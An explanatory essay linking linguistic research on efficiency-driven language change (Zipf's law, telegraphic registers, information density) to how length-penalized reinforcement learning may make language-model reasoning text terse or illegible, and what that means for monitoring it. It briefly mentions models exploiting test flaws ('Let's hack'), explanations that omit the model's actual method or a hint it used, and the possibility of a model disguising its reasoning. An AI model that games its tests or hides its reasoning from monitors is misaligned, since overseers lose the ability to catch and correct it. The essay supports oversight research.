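# What linguistic research on efficiency-driven language change predicts for machine reasoning text

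## Reasoning text and four ways it can be hard to read

Reasoning text, which researchers also call chain of thought, is the text that a large language model writes before it gives an answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that anyone who remembers school geometry can follow. The question asks for the perimeter of a right triangle whose two short sides are 5 and 12 cm. A typical model writes that it still needs the third side, gets 13 cm from Pythagoras's theorem, adds the three lengths and answers 30 cm.

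After long training by trial and reward, however, some models write text that is terse or full of private terms, and a few published passages from released models are close to unreadable. Human language sometimes changes in similar ways. People who paid for telegrams by the word left out the small words, note-takers abbreviate, and trades develop vocabularies that outsiders can't follow. Linguists know a fair amount about when this happens and who is worse off for it, so their findings may help predict how machines will write.

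### How a model writes, and why it writes before answering

A language model reads and writes in tokens. A token is often a whole common word or a piece of a rare one. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* puts the average for English at about four characters, or three-quarters of a word. In one widely used vocabulary, "trumpet" is a single token, while the rarer "flugelhorn" takes four (*The difference between tokens and words*, 2025).

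To write, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. It picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probability of a passage is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it.

The model can use its own text as a scratchpad because each new token becomes input for the next round. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains why hard problems require one. Nearly all leading models are transformers, a type of network in which the computation for each token passes upward through a fixed stack of layers. A result from a high layer can reach a lower one only if the model writes a token, which enters at the bottom in the next round. So a calculation with more successive steps than the stack can hold has to go through the text at some point.

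This guarantees that the needed information is somewhere in the text, but a person may still be unable to read it. Korbak and colleagues thought that people generally could, because a model first learns language from a huge body of human writing and tends to keep using words roughly as people do.

### What training rewards

That first stage, pretraining, teaches a model to predict the next token of existing text. Developers then train the model further, and the two main methods constrain its wording in very different ways.

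Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce example texts. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) explains that each example contains a question, a written-out solution and an answer, and that training makes each token of the solution more probable. If the example reads "so there are 24 pens", a model that is more likely to write "that makes 24 pens" gets no credit for that wording, even though it is equally true.

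Reinforcement learning on answers supplies no wording at all. The model gets a question, writes whatever reasoning text it writes, and receives a reward if its final answer passes a check. The judge is usually a program; Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, mentions unit tests for code and exact-match checks. As Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Native Reasoning Models*, put it, the method reinforces any reasoning text that yields a correct answer. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, write the quantity that training raises as a sum, which in words is:

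P(answer | question) = Σ P(text | question) × P(answer | question, text)

The sum includes every reasoning text the model could write. A text contributes more when the right answer is more likely to follow it, and no term depends on whether the text is good English, or English at all.

The best-known example is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek-AI trained without first fine-tuning it on human solutions (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). The model made 16 attempts at each question. An attempt earned one reward for a correct answer and another for putting the reasoning between two markers, and the developers imposed no other condition. The training procedure subtracted the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divided the result by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, and the format reward is ignored, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about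 0.43, so each correct attempt scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes each correct attempt more probable as a whole, including any words that did not help the model reach the answer.

Accuracy on AIME, a math competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent over the training run. The reasoning text grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens. It was also hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese.

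Long text takes time and costs money. OpenAI bills its customers for reasoning tokens even though they don't appear as answer text. Many developers therefore add a length penalty, a deduction from the reward for each token of reasoning text. *Think Dense, Not Long* (Peng, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the basic version, in which a wrong answer earns 0 and a correct one earns 1 minus a small factor times the number of tokens. If the factor were 0.0001, a correct answer after 400 tokens would earn 0.96 and one after 2,000 tokens would earn 0.80. The penalty deducts the same amount for every token, whether it belongs to a needed step or to filler.

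The price can be too high. Peng and colleagues worked with a small model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems:

| Training | Average tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 1,683 | 81.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, no penalty | 1,921 | 85.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, basic penalty | 421 | 76.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, refined penalty | 1,211 | 85.0% |

The refined penalty, which the paper proposes, compares correct attempts only with other correct attempts and is weaker on hard problems. It removed more than a third of the text while matching the accuracy of training without a penalty, so the removed text was evidently surplus. The basic penalty cut much more, including text that the model needed.

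### Why people read it, and what reading can show

People want to read reasoning text to see what a model is doing and why, and developers also run automatic monitors over it. Korbak and colleagues report that models that exploit flaws in their tests often reveal this in their reasoning, with phrases such as "Let's hack", and that a monitor with access to the reasoning can catch misbehavior more effectively than one with access only to actions. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* lists such monitoring as one of the company's layers of protection, along with safety training and tests of behavior.

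For this to work, the text must be both legible and faithful, which are easy to confuse. Legibility is how well a reader other than the writer can follow a text. Faithfulness is whether the text reflects how the model reached its answer.

Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, grade legibility from 0 to 4. Text gets a 0 if it is gibberish or in a language other than the user's, and a 4 if it is easy to follow throughout, even if the reasoning is confused or mistaken. When another language model did the grading, five models from 2025 averaged between 97 and 99.9 percent of the maximum score on hard problems they had solved.

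High scores of this kind are weak evidence of faithfulness. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, had to add 36 and 59. Measurements inside the network showed that it combined a rough estimate, of something near 36 plus something near 60, with ordinary addition. When the experimenters asked how it got the sum, its explanation was the schoolbook method of adding digits and carrying the one. This explanation is clear but leaves out the estimate. In another experiment they cite, researchers included an answer in the question as a hint. Responses from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the hint only about 25 and 39 percent of the time, respectively. Barez and colleagues concede that such tests may overstate the problem.

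Even a reader who trusts the text can misjudge which parts of it mattered. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) restarted models from successive points in their own reasoning, many times from each, and counted how often the models reached the same final answer. In one geometry problem, the model wrote that it had perhaps made an error in the problem setup, which did not change its chance of reaching its final answer. A later step reads almost the same, saying that the error was perhaps in the coordinates of point A, but it raised that chance from about 52 to about 94 percent.

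Reasoning text could also be faithful but illegible, for example if a model did all its work in an abbreviated notation of its own. In practice the two properties may rise together. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) reports that training for faithfulness also raised legibility scores somewhat. But faithfulness and legibility involve separate arguments and measurements, and the comparison with human language bears on legibility.

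Legibility also depends on who is reading. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave two much weaker models the reasoning of 12 models, cut off at various points, and recorded how often the weaker models could finish the problem. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12 and repeated itself least, but it ranked 11th in how much its text helped the weaker models. The most accurate models did not always rank low, however. Kimi-K2-Thinking, which was also among the most accurate but wrote at much greater length, ranked first.

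### Four kinds of opacity

Text can be hard to read in several ways, which need different remedies. Here is an invented line of reasoning, first in plain English and then in four opaque versions.

| Version | The line |
|---|---|
| Plain | Each of the 4 boxes holds 6 pens, so there are 24 pens, and after Ana takes 5, 19 pens are left. |
| Omission | 4 boxes, 6 each, 24; minus 5, 19. |
| Private code | Bx4 blen p6, 24; trug A5, 19. |
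| Shifted meaning | Each of the 4 boxes costs 6, so the price is 24, and after Ana pays 5, 19 is left. |
| Empty text | Boxes, the boxes, and so the boxes, so, lantern, the boxes again, boxes. |

In omission, the writer leaves out words that a reader must restore from context. Someone who has read the question about Ana and her pens does this without noticing, but someone who sees only the line itself can check the arithmetic and still not know what the numbers count. If the writer also drops whole steps, the reader has to redo part of the reasoning. Emmons and colleagues score this separately, as coverage.

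A private code consists of abbreviations or new terms that need a key. Even a reader who knows English and the question needs the key, or enough further examples, to work out that "blen" means multiplying containers by contents or that "trug" means taking something away. A patient reader can infer the meaning of "blen" from seeing 4, 6 and 24 on one line, but most prose offers no such clues. Sullivan and Koller reproduce a real example in the style of Anthropic's Claude models, "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", next to its plain equivalent, "Only owners can merge", which is shorter.

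Shifted meaning is more likely to mislead. The writer uses familiar words in senses the reader doesn't know, such as "costs" for "holds", "price" for the number of pens, and "pays" for "takes". The line is fluent and its sums are right, so a reader without the question will take it for a statement about money. The reader must first notice that something is wrong, most likely by comparing the line with the question, and then learn the new senses from repeated use. Sullivan and Koller found a milder case in a small model after reinforcement learning on school word problems. The model wrote about the cost of a dog when the sum was about the cost of grooming.

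Empty text consists of repetition or stray words that carry no content, so there is nothing to recover. Reading alone can't distinguish it from a code, which also looks like noise without its key. An experiment like the one by Du and colleagues might, by restarting the model just before and just after the passage and testing whether its chances of reaching the answer differ.

Real passages mix these kinds, but they're worth keeping apart because they save different amounts of effort. Omission cuts the plain line from 22 words to 8. The private code cuts it to 7, but some of that saving may disappear when counted in tokens, because a coinage like "blen" can split into several, just as "flugelhorn" does. Shifted meaning saves two words, and empty text only adds words. Saved effort therefore has a good chance of explaining why omission makes text opaque, and some chance of explaining private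 codes. For the other two kinds, it probably isn't enough of an explanation by itself.

### The comparison with human language

The comparison covers only written text. Some experimental models reason in internal vectors, which are lists of numbers that never become words, and research on human language is of little help with these. A model might also disguise its reasoning on purpose. This is a separate danger, and OpenAI thinks it is unlikely to be a major problem with current models.

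What remains is a question about pressures. Which ones made human language opaque to outsiders, and do the same ones act on a model during training? Any case from linguistics, a telegram or a trade jargon, can stand beside a training run on four points:

- who pays for length
- who reads the text
- who must learn the language
- what holds the form in place

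## Why languages shorten: the writer's effort and the reader's need

A short message takes less effort to write than a long one, but it gives the reader less help in working out what it means. Linguists call a language communicatively efficient when it conveys messages reliably with the least total effort for writer and reader. The American linguist George Kingsley Zipf argued from 1935 onward that this trade-off shapes a language's words, and researchers are still testing the idea.

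### Why frequent words are short

Zipf's law of abbreviation is the tendency of frequent words to be shorter than rare ones. English speakers use "it", "go" and "nice" far more often than "entity", "locomote" and "agreeable". *Frequency, Informativity and Word Length* (Levshina, 2022) reports that researchers have found the pattern in all 986 languages they have checked, which come from 80 families. *The optimality of word lengths* (Petrini, Casas-i-Muñoz and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how the pattern might arise. People who need to talk about a refrigerator can't say "oven" just because it's shorter, but if they often need to say "refrigerator", they can shorten it to "fridge".

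Ferrer-i-Cancho, Bentz and Seguin (2015), in *Compression and the origins of Zipf's law of abbreviation*, derive the law from coding theory, the mathematics of compressing messages. They start from the average length of a message:

L = p₁l₁ + p₂l₂ + p₃l₃ + …

Here p is the probability of each message and l is its length in symbols. Suppose a weather station sends one of four reports and has only the symbols 0 and 1:

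| Report | Probability | First code | Second code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun | 1/2 | 0 | 111 |
| Cloud | 1/4 | 10 | 110 |
| Rain | 1/8 | 110 | 10 |
| Snow | 1/8 | 111 | 0 |
| Average length | | 1.75 | 2.625 |

The first code has lengths 1, 2, 3 and 3, so its average is 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/8 × 3 + 1/8 × 3 = 1.75 symbols. The second code uses the same four strings in the opposite order, so its average is 2.625 symbols, 50% more.

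Whenever a frequent report has a longer string than a rarer one, exchanging the two lowers the average length. In the second code, exchanging the strings for sun and snow lowers it to 1.875, and then exchanging those for cloud and rain lowers it to 1.75. Ferrer-i-Cancho and colleagues prove that such exchanges reduce the average effort for a vocabulary of any size, as long as longer words take more effort. Each such exchange also brings the vocabulary closer to Zipf's law. Speakers could therefore arrive at Zipf's law by shortening one common word at a time, without any overall plan.

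The station has only two symbols, so it can't give every report a single symbol, and its reader must be able to tell where one report ends and the next begins. In the first code, 0110 can only mean sun and then rain. Under these conditions, the best length for a message is minus the logarithm of its probability (to base 2, for two symbols), rounded up, which gives exactly 1, 2, 3 and 3. Without these conditions the minimum length would be zero, because, as Petrini and colleagues remark, a speaker can always compress perfectly by not communicating.

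Their own study measures how close real vocabularies come to the ideal. A language scores 0 percent if it assigns its existing word lengths to words at random and 100 percent if it assigns them optimally. The weather code after one exchange would score 75 percent. Real languages averaged 62 or 67 percent in writing, depending on the collection of texts, and 65 percent in speech, where the researchers measured the duration of words.

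A fully compressed code is also fragile. If the first symbol of "10" arrives wrong, the reader gets "00" and records two reports of sun instead of one of cloud, with no sign of a mistake. Ferrer-i-Cancho and colleagues point out that a sender has to add redundancy back to protect a message against noise. *Word Forms Reflect Trade-Offs Between Speaker Effort and Robust Listener Recognition* applies this to vocabulary, where listeners need rare words to have distinctive forms, and this limits how far speakers can shorten them.

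### Is saved effort the cause?

The law could also arise by chance. In *Some Effects of Intermittent Silence*, Miller (1957) imagined a monkey hitting typewriter keys at random. If 18 percent of its keystrokes hit the space bar, about the rate in English, each extra letter makes a particular word about 32 times rarer, because the other 82 percent are divided among 26 letters. The monkey's most frequent words are therefore its shortest, although it is not trying to save effort and has no reader.

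Unlike the monkey, people know whole words and choose them for their meaning. Ferrer-i-Cancho and colleagues add that when two words consist of the same sounds, speakers tend to pronounce the more frequent one faster, which random typing can't explain. But Miller had already noticed that the monkey's output is itself an optimal code under the constraints he set, and *Optimal coding and the origins of Zipfian laws* (2019) makes the same argument. So a good match between a vocabulary and an optimal code doesn't show how the match arose.

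An experiment can separate the pressures of the writer's effort and the reader's need. In *Zipf's Law of Abbreviation and the Principle of Least Effort*, Kanwal, Smith and colleagues (2017) taught 124 people online the names of two plant-like alien objects. One object appeared 24 times during training and the other 8 times. Each had its own long name, "zopekil" or "zopudon", and they shared the short name "zop". Participants then named the objects, which still appeared at the same three-to-one ratio.

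In two of the four conditions, a partner had to work out from the name which object the participant meant. In two conditions, names also took time to send, because participants had to hold down the mouse button while the letters appeared one by one, 1.2 seconds apart. A long name took 8.4 seconds and "zop" took 3.6.

| Condition | Partner must understand | Length costs time | What most participants did | Average letters if they always did so |
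|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined | Yes | Yes | "Zop" for the frequent object, long name for the rare one | 4 |
| Accuracy | Yes | No | Long names for both | 7 |
| Time | No | Yes | "Zop" for both | 3 |
| Neither | No | No | Mostly long names | – |

Zipf's pattern appeared reliably only when both pressures were present. With time pressure alone, most people called everything "zop", which would not have told a partner which object they meant. In the Combined condition, participants increasingly shortened the frequent object's name as the game went on, but mostly kept the rare object's long name, because calling both objects "zop" would have caused confusion.

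About a third of the participants in the Combined condition settled on some other system. Some used "zop" for the rare object, which raises the average to six letters. Kanwal and colleagues suspect that one player happened to send "zop" for the rare object early on, the partner guessed correctly, and switching would then have risked mistakes. So a pair can get stuck with an inefficient convention even under the right pressures.

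### Frequency or predictability

A rare word can still be easy to predict. "Amok" is rare in English, but it isn't very surprising after "run". Linguists measure how surprising a word is by its information content, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of its probability in context. A word with a probability of 1/2 carries 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/8 carries 3 bits.

*Word lengths are optimized for efficient communication* (Piantadosi, Tily and Gibson, 2011) reported that across 10 languages, average information content predicted word length much better than frequency did. The idea is that listeners can take in only so much information per second, so an efficient language should supply it at a steady rate. Words that carry a lot of information should be long, and words that carry little in their usual context, such as "amok", should be short.

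Ferrer-i-Cancho and Moscoso del Prado Martín showed in *Information content versus word length in random typing* (2012) that random typing also makes information content rise with word length. Piantadosi and colleagues replied in *Information content versus word length in natural language* (2013) that frequency and information content are the same quantity in random typing. Random typing therefore can't explain why information content predicts word length better than frequency does.

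The more serious challenge came when Meylan and Griffiths (2021), in *The Challenges of Large-Scale, Web-Based Language Datasets*, reanalyzed the 2011 result with stricter rules about what counts as a word. Support for the result weakened considerably, and frequency was the better predictor in most of the languages.

In *Revisiting the Optimality of Word Lengths* (2023), Pimentel, Meister and colleagues used neural language models to estimate information content in 13 languages, and they also corrected the theory. Suppose a word carries 2 bits in ten contexts and 24 bits in an eleventh, and listeners can handle 2 bits per letter. The average is 4 bits, so the 2011 formula gives the word two letters. In the eleventh context, each letter would then have to carry 12 bits. If the penalty grows with the square of the deviation from 2 bits per letter, the best length is seven letters.

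Frequency still predicted word length better than information content did on nearly every measure, with English as a partial exception. Surprisingly, information content predicted length less well when better language models were used to estimate it. Pimentel and colleagues found that the estimates from weaker models resembled frequency more closely, which may be why the older studies favored information content. *How to Compute the Probability of a Word* (2024) corrects another error in such estimates, and the correction further weakens the 2011 account.

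This dispute is about the length of words in the dictionary, but speakers also choose between existing forms in each sentence, and the evidence that predictability matters is better for those choices. Piantadosi and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants had to choose between pairs such as "chimp" and "chimpanzee". Participants preferred the short form when the context made the word predictable and the long form when it did not. Kanwal and colleagues describe the same preference with invented words in *Language-users choose short words in predictive contexts in an artificial language task*.

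A language model writing reasoning text is in the speaker's position. It can't change the length of a token, but at every step it can choose which token to write or leave something out. Predictability in context is therefore the better guide to what it should shorten.

### When shortening pays for a model

Reinforcement learning that rewards answers without penalizing length resembles the Accuracy condition, because nothing favors shorter text. Experiments with neural networks that invent their own codes hint at what can result. *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks* (Galke and Raviv, 2024) reports that these networks used needlessly long messages, even for frequent meanings, until researchers penalized length.

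A length penalty adds the second pressure. In its simplest form, the average reward is

reward = probability of a correct answer − penalty × number of tokens

With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and a penalty of 0.0001 per token, dropping 500 tokens reduces the penalty by 0.05. This raises the expected reward if accuracy falls by less than five percentage points. If the tokens only restate the question, dropping them doesn't reduce accuracy. If they contain a check that corrects 8 answers in 100, dropping them lowers the expected reward for correct answers by 0.08, more than the 0.05 saved in penalties, so training should preserve them.

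A model can lose a lot of accuracy this way while its reward goes up. In the experiment by Peng and colleagues, the basic penalty cut 1,500 tokens and lowered accuracy by nine points compared with training without a penalty. Under the simple formula, that change raises the reward whenever the penalty is above 0.00006 per token.

The pressure to shorten depends on how hard the question is, because the basic penalty applies only to correct answers. If a model that used to answer 80 percent of such questions correctly cuts its output from 2,000 tokens to 1,500, again at a penalty of 0.0001 per token, the cut raises its average reward as long as accuracy falls by less than about 4.7 points. If it used to answer 40 percent correctly, the limit is about 2.4 points.

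Scoring attempts against each other, as DeepSeek-AI did for R1-Zero, would widen this gap if a developer also penalized length. Suppose all 16 attempts at an easy question are correct, eight with 400 tokens and eight with 2,000. After the penalty, the short attempts earn 0.96 and the long ones 0.80, so the average is 0.88 and the standard deviation is 0.08. Subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation gives the short attempts +1 and the long ones −1, the same scores that eight right and eight wrong answers would get without a penalty. A penalty ten times smaller would give the same scores, because the standard deviation would also be ten times smaller. So the pressure to shorten should be greatest on questions that the model already answers reliably.

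A correctness reward with a length penalty looks much like the Combined condition, except that the model is both the sender and the partner. It writes the reasoning text and then has to reach the answer using it. Unless the developers add a term for it, the reward doesn't depend on whether anyone else could reach the answer from the same text.

### Two differences from people

A speaker's effort grows with the number of sounds, a writer's with the number of letters, and a model's computation with the number of tokens. Shortening "refrigerator" to "fridge" saves a writer six letters, but it saves a model nothing if both words are single tokens. An unusual abbreviation may even take more tokens than the full word.

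Much of the shortening that Zipf described is already built into a model's token vocabulary. Developers usually build this vocabulary by merging character sequences that often occur together, so common words tend to be single tokens. Reinforcement learning doesn't change the vocabulary, so a model under a length penalty can't add a shorter form to it, as English speakers did with "fridge". It can only choose other existing tokens or write fewer of them.

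The other difference is that writing a token also gives the model more computation. Zhao, Land and colleagues (2026) note in *Shorthand for Thought* that each token a model generates takes one full pass through the network. Redundancy in human language mostly helps the reader recover lost words, but for a model, a redundant word might help the writer, because it allows another pass before the model commits to a result. Such a word carries almost no information but can still be worth its 0.0001 in the formula above. A sentence that repeats the question may therefore be padding, or the model may be using the extra passes to prepare its next step.

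### How much of the text is predictable

Zhao and colleagues directly measured one kind of redundancy in reasoning text. They noticed that models often use stock phrases such as "Wait, hold on" and "let's check", and that once a model has begun such a phrase, the rest is usually easy to predict. They collected frequent phrases from each model's own reasoning, filtered them, and turned each of the 250 most common remaining phrases into a single new token.

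In 10,000 reasoning texts by QwQ-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, these phrases covered 15.2 percent of all token positions. Outside the phrases, the model's uncertainty about the next token averaged 1.27 bits, where a fair coin toss counts as 1 bit. Uncertainty was 33 percent lower than that for the second token of two-token phrases, and 79 percent lower for the tokens after the first in phrases of 16 or more tokens. Three-token phrases showed no reduction.

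They then taught three models to use the new tokens through supervised fine-tuning. On five sets of math problems, the reasoning texts became 8.1 percent shorter on average. When the researchers fine-tuned the models on the same data without the new tokens, length changed by only about half a percent, so the reduction came from the tokens. The reduction is smaller than 15.2 percent partly because a merged phrase still takes up one token, so merging a two-token phrase removes only half its length.

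Accuracy mostly showed no clear change, but for 11 of the 15 combinations of model and problem set, the results were too noisy to rule out a shift of two percentage points. In one case, accuracy fell from 78.1 to 74.8 percent. It also fell to 75.2 percent when the same model was fine-tuned without the new tokens, so the fine-tuning may have caused more of the drop than the shorthand did.

The text stays readable because software turns each merged token back into the full phrase, so a person sees ordinary English. The researchers chose the phrases and taught them to the models, so the models didn't invent the shorthand under a reward. The experiment gives an estimate of how much a model can shorten its text without dropping any content. The estimate is cautious because a filter excluded phrases that ran across clauses or joined several digits. Without that filter, a larger set of 1,000 merges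 would have compressed the text by about 28 percent rather than 10.

### What a penalty should cut first

A model under a length penalty has no merged tokens available, so it has to leave words out. The theory predicts that it will start with frequent, predictable material: the ends of stock phrases, repetitions of the question and, as in telegrams, grammatical words. The measurements by Zhao and colleagues suggest that the first word of a phrase should outlast the rest. For example, "Wait" marks a change of direction that the model could hardly have predicted, while "hold on" adds little once "Wait" is there.

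Some stock phrases may also be more useful than others. In the texts that Zhao and colleagues examined, phrases for checking a result led to a new approach about twice as often when the final answer was correct. When the answer was wrong, one expression of doubt more often followed another. These are only correlations, but if they reflect what helps produce correct answers, a penalty should remove repeated doubt before it removes checks.

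The model should drop numbers and intermediate results last, because they're hard to predict and later steps depend on them. It should rarely abbreviate words unless doing so reduces the token count. It would be evidence against this account if a model penalized for length kept its stock phrases and dropped its intermediate results, or if it shortened words without reducing the token count. Keeping predictable words would be weaker evidence against it, since the model might need the computation done while producing them.

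Shortening should stop when the model has so much trouble following its own text that the loss of accuracy from another cut would outweigh the tokens saved. A more capable model can probably shorten its text further before this happens. That would fit GPT-OSS-120B, which was highly accurate but whose text gave weaker models little help. A human reader may be unable to follow the text long before the model has trouble with it, and a reward of this kind does not discourage shortening past that point.

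## Telegraphic style: leaving out what a reader can restore

People who sent telegrams paid for every word, so they left out words that a reader could restore from grammar and context. In this telegraphic style, the remaining words keep their usual forms and meanings.

Telegraphic style leaves out words that a reader can restore from grammar. A doctor who writes "Patient stable, no fever" has dropped "the", "is", "and" and "has", and anyone who knows English can put them back. Abbreviations such as "Pt" for "patient" and jargon such as "afebrile" for "without fever" are different, because readers can't work them out from grammar and need a glossary.

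### What writers drop and what they keep

Linguists call a variety of language that belongs to a particular situation a register. Zwicky and Zwicky (1981), in *Telegraphic registers in written English*, examined registers in which writers aim above all to be brief, and related their forms to the settings in which people use them. The setting matters because it determines what the reader already knows, as these invented examples illustrate:

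| Register | Example | Left out | What lets the reader restore it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telegram | Arriving Paris Tuesday. Send money. | "I am", "in", "on" | The sender's name is on the telegram |
| Headline | Minister in hospital after crash | Articles, "is" | English grammar |
| Recipe | Beat until stiff, then add to bowl. | "The egg whites", "them", "the" | The previous step |
| Diary | Went to town. Saw Mary. | "I" | A diary has one writer |

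A diarist can drop "I", but a headline writer can't drop "minister", because the reader couldn't otherwise tell who is in the hospital. All four registers keep names, numbers, most main verbs and the word "not". Diplomats and officers sometimes even wrote "not repeat not" in cables so that losing one word couldn't reverse an order.

People also make similar omissions to help a listener understand. Ferguson and DeBose (1977), in *Simplified registers, broken language, and pidginization*, use the term "simplified registers" for conventional ways of addressing someone who knows the language less well than usual, such as a foreigner. A shopkeeper might tell a tourist, "Shop closed, you come tomorrow," dropping "is" to make the sentence easier to follow. The sender of a telegram drops it to save money and relies on the reader's full command of the language, and a model under a length penalty is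 in a similar position.

### Why these words go first

Uniform information density, the idea that an efficient speaker supplies information at a steady rate, also applies to optional words. Levy and Jaeger (2007), in *Speakers optimize information density through syntactic reduction*, tested it on sentences like "How big is the family (that) you cook for?" If the speaker leaves out "that", the word "you" has to convey both that a new clause has begun and that its subject is "you". If the speaker includes "that", it marks the new clause, and "you" only has to convey the subject.

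Suppose the news that a clause is starting and the identity of its first word each carry 3 bits, and the listener's difficulty with a word is the square of its information in bits. Without "that", the first word carries all 6 bits, and the difficulty is 6² = 36. With "that", the information is split between two words, and the difficulty falls by half to 3² + 3² = 18. If each piece of information carries only 1 bit, "that" lowers the difficulty by just 2. If the effort of saying another word is equivalent to 10, a speaker should say "that" in the first case and drop it in the second. The argument requires difficulty to grow faster than information, and Levy and Jaeger acknowledge that this still needed testing.

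They collected 3,452 such clauses from recorded American telephone conversations. They estimated how predictable the next word would have been without "that" by using a copy of the conversations with every optional "that" deleted. Speakers dropped "that" more often when what followed was predictable. This remained true after the researchers controlled for speaker fluency, clause length and other known influences.

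In *Redundancy and reduction*, Jaeger (2010) studied 6,716 clauses of another type, as in "I know (that) you need to go". Speakers included "that" in only 17.5 percent of them, but the rate varied widely by verb. In these conversations, "guess" introduces such a clause in 62.3 percent of its uses, so the clause's arrival carries about 0.7 bits of information, and speakers said "that" 1 percent of the time. "Worry" introduces one in only 3.2 percent of its uses, so the clause's arrival carries about 5 bits, and speakers said "that" 75 percent of the time. Information content explained more of the variation in the use of "that" than any other influence Jaeger tested.

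It is less certain how much of this is due to information density. Some verbs may take "that" more often than others regardless of density. When Jaeger let each verb have its own base rate of "that", the amount by which information content improved the statistical fit fell from 263 to 7.1, which was still significant. Another theory is that speakers say "that" to gain time when the next word isn't ready. In Jaeger's data, a pause at the start of the clause roughly tripled the odds of "that", so both explanations may be partly right. The second has a parallel in language models, which get an extra pass of computation with every word they write.

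Speakers dropped what was predictable whether or not the result was ambiguous, so relying on predictability may not keep text clear. In 1,012 of the clauses, leaving out "that" could briefly mislead a listener. For example, after "I know many of them", the listener may think that the speaker is acquainted with these people, until the sentence continues "are doing it". Speakers were no more likely to say "that" in such cases.

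### How readers repair what is missing

Readers restore some missing words without noticing. Gibson (2016), in *Language processing over a noisy channel*, describes experiments that he, Leon Bergen and Steven Piantadosi published in 2013. Participants read odd sentences such as "The mother gave the candle the daughter" and answered questions such as whether the daughter received something. Someone who answers yes has mentally restored "to" before "the daughter".

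According to the theory, readers weigh how plausible an intended sentence is and how likely an error is to have turned it into the one on the page. Suppose it is 100 times more plausible for a mother to give a candle to her daughter than the reverse, and that a writer drops a given small word by mistake 1 time in 50. The repaired reading then scores 100 × 1/50 = 2, against about 1 for the literal one. If the repair requires two dropped words, it scores only 100 × 1/2,500 = 0.04, so the literal reading scores higher.

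The results fit this pattern:

| Simplest repair, or change to the experiment | Literal readings |
|---|---|
| Two changes, as in "The ball kicked the girl" | 93.4% |
| One change, average | 56.1% |
| One change: restore a missing word | 46.0% |
| One change: remove an extra word | 66.1% |
| One change, with errors in half of the 60 filler sentences | 42.7% |
| One change, with more implausible sentences in the mix | 72.6% |

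Readers therefore restored a single missing word more often than not, and they made more repairs when the surrounding text had many errors. Bergen, Levy and Gibson also found evidence in *Verb omission errors* that people handle missing verbs in this rational way. Telegraphic text omits words throughout, so it should encourage such repairs.

This usually helps, but readers correct text toward what they find plausible. If a model's reasoning takes a strange turn, a reader used to missing words may silently correct it to something sensible, which would be a serious problem for anyone reading to catch strange behavior. *Comprehenders' Error Correction Mechanisms Are Finely Calibrated to Language Production Statistics* also reports that readers' corrections match the errors people actually make. This adds a difficulty, because a model may drop words where people rarely do.

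Psychologists still disagree about why participants give wrong answers. *Constraints on Exchange Edits During Noisy‐Channel Inference* describes a rival view, that participants understand the odd sentence correctly and make their mistake only when working out their answer. If this view is right, the percentages above overstate how often people misread.

### One sentence, cut three times

Here is an invented line from the reasoning of a model that is looking for a software fault:

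| Cut | Text | Words |
|---|---|---|
| None | The test is failing because the server has been offline since the update, so the new code is not at fault. | 21 |
| Articles, "is" and "has been" | Test failing because server offline since update, so new code not at fault. | 13 |
| "Because" and "so" | Test failing, server offline since update, new code not at fault. | 11 |
| "Not at" | Test failing, server offline since update, new code fault. | 9 |

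The first cut removes eight words that any reader of English can restore. After the second cut, the line could be either an argument that the new code is not at fault or a list of three separate findings. Someone checking the model's work can no longer tell whether it inferred that the code was fine or found this out in some other way. The third cut reverses the conclusion. Nothing alerts the reader to this, because new code often breaks tests and the wrong reading is plausible.

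Even the first kind of cut can make a headline ambiguous. The invented headline "Guard found safe in vault" could mean "A guard found a safe in the vault" or "The guard was found safe in the vault". Each reading restores three small words, and both are plausible, so neither of the reader's two criteria favors one over the other. The reader can resolve the ambiguity from the article below the headline or, in reasoning text, from the question and the earlier steps.

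### When models write tersely

Early experiments asked models to be brief. Xu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Draft*, told models to use at most five words per reasoning step and gave them a few examples. For a problem about lollipops, the example reads "20 - x = 12; x = 20 - 12 = 8". It leaves out the people, the lollipops and all the verbs, but someone who has read the question can follow it easily.

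On the grade-school problems of GSM8K, terse reasoning cut GPT-4o's text from 205 to 44 tokens, while accuracy fell from 95.4 to 91.1 percent. Accuracy without any reasoning text was 53.3 percent, so the shorter text kept most of the gain from reasoning. On questions about coin flips, accuracy did not fall. But the results depended heavily on having examples in the prompt. Without them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 65.5 percent on GSM8K with terse reasoning, against 90.4 percent with ordinary reasoning. Even with examples, small models scored 8 to 27 points lower than they did with ordinary reasoning.

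*TokenSkip* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained models on reasoning from which the least important tokens had been deleted. It measured importance with a small model trained on GPT-4's judgments of which words matter. That model rated equations as important and words such as "so" and "since" as much less so. The paper didn't use predictability as the measure, partly because it marks the ends of sentences as dispensable. This complicates the theory, because the next step may need a highly predictable token, such as the 42 after "2 × 21 =".

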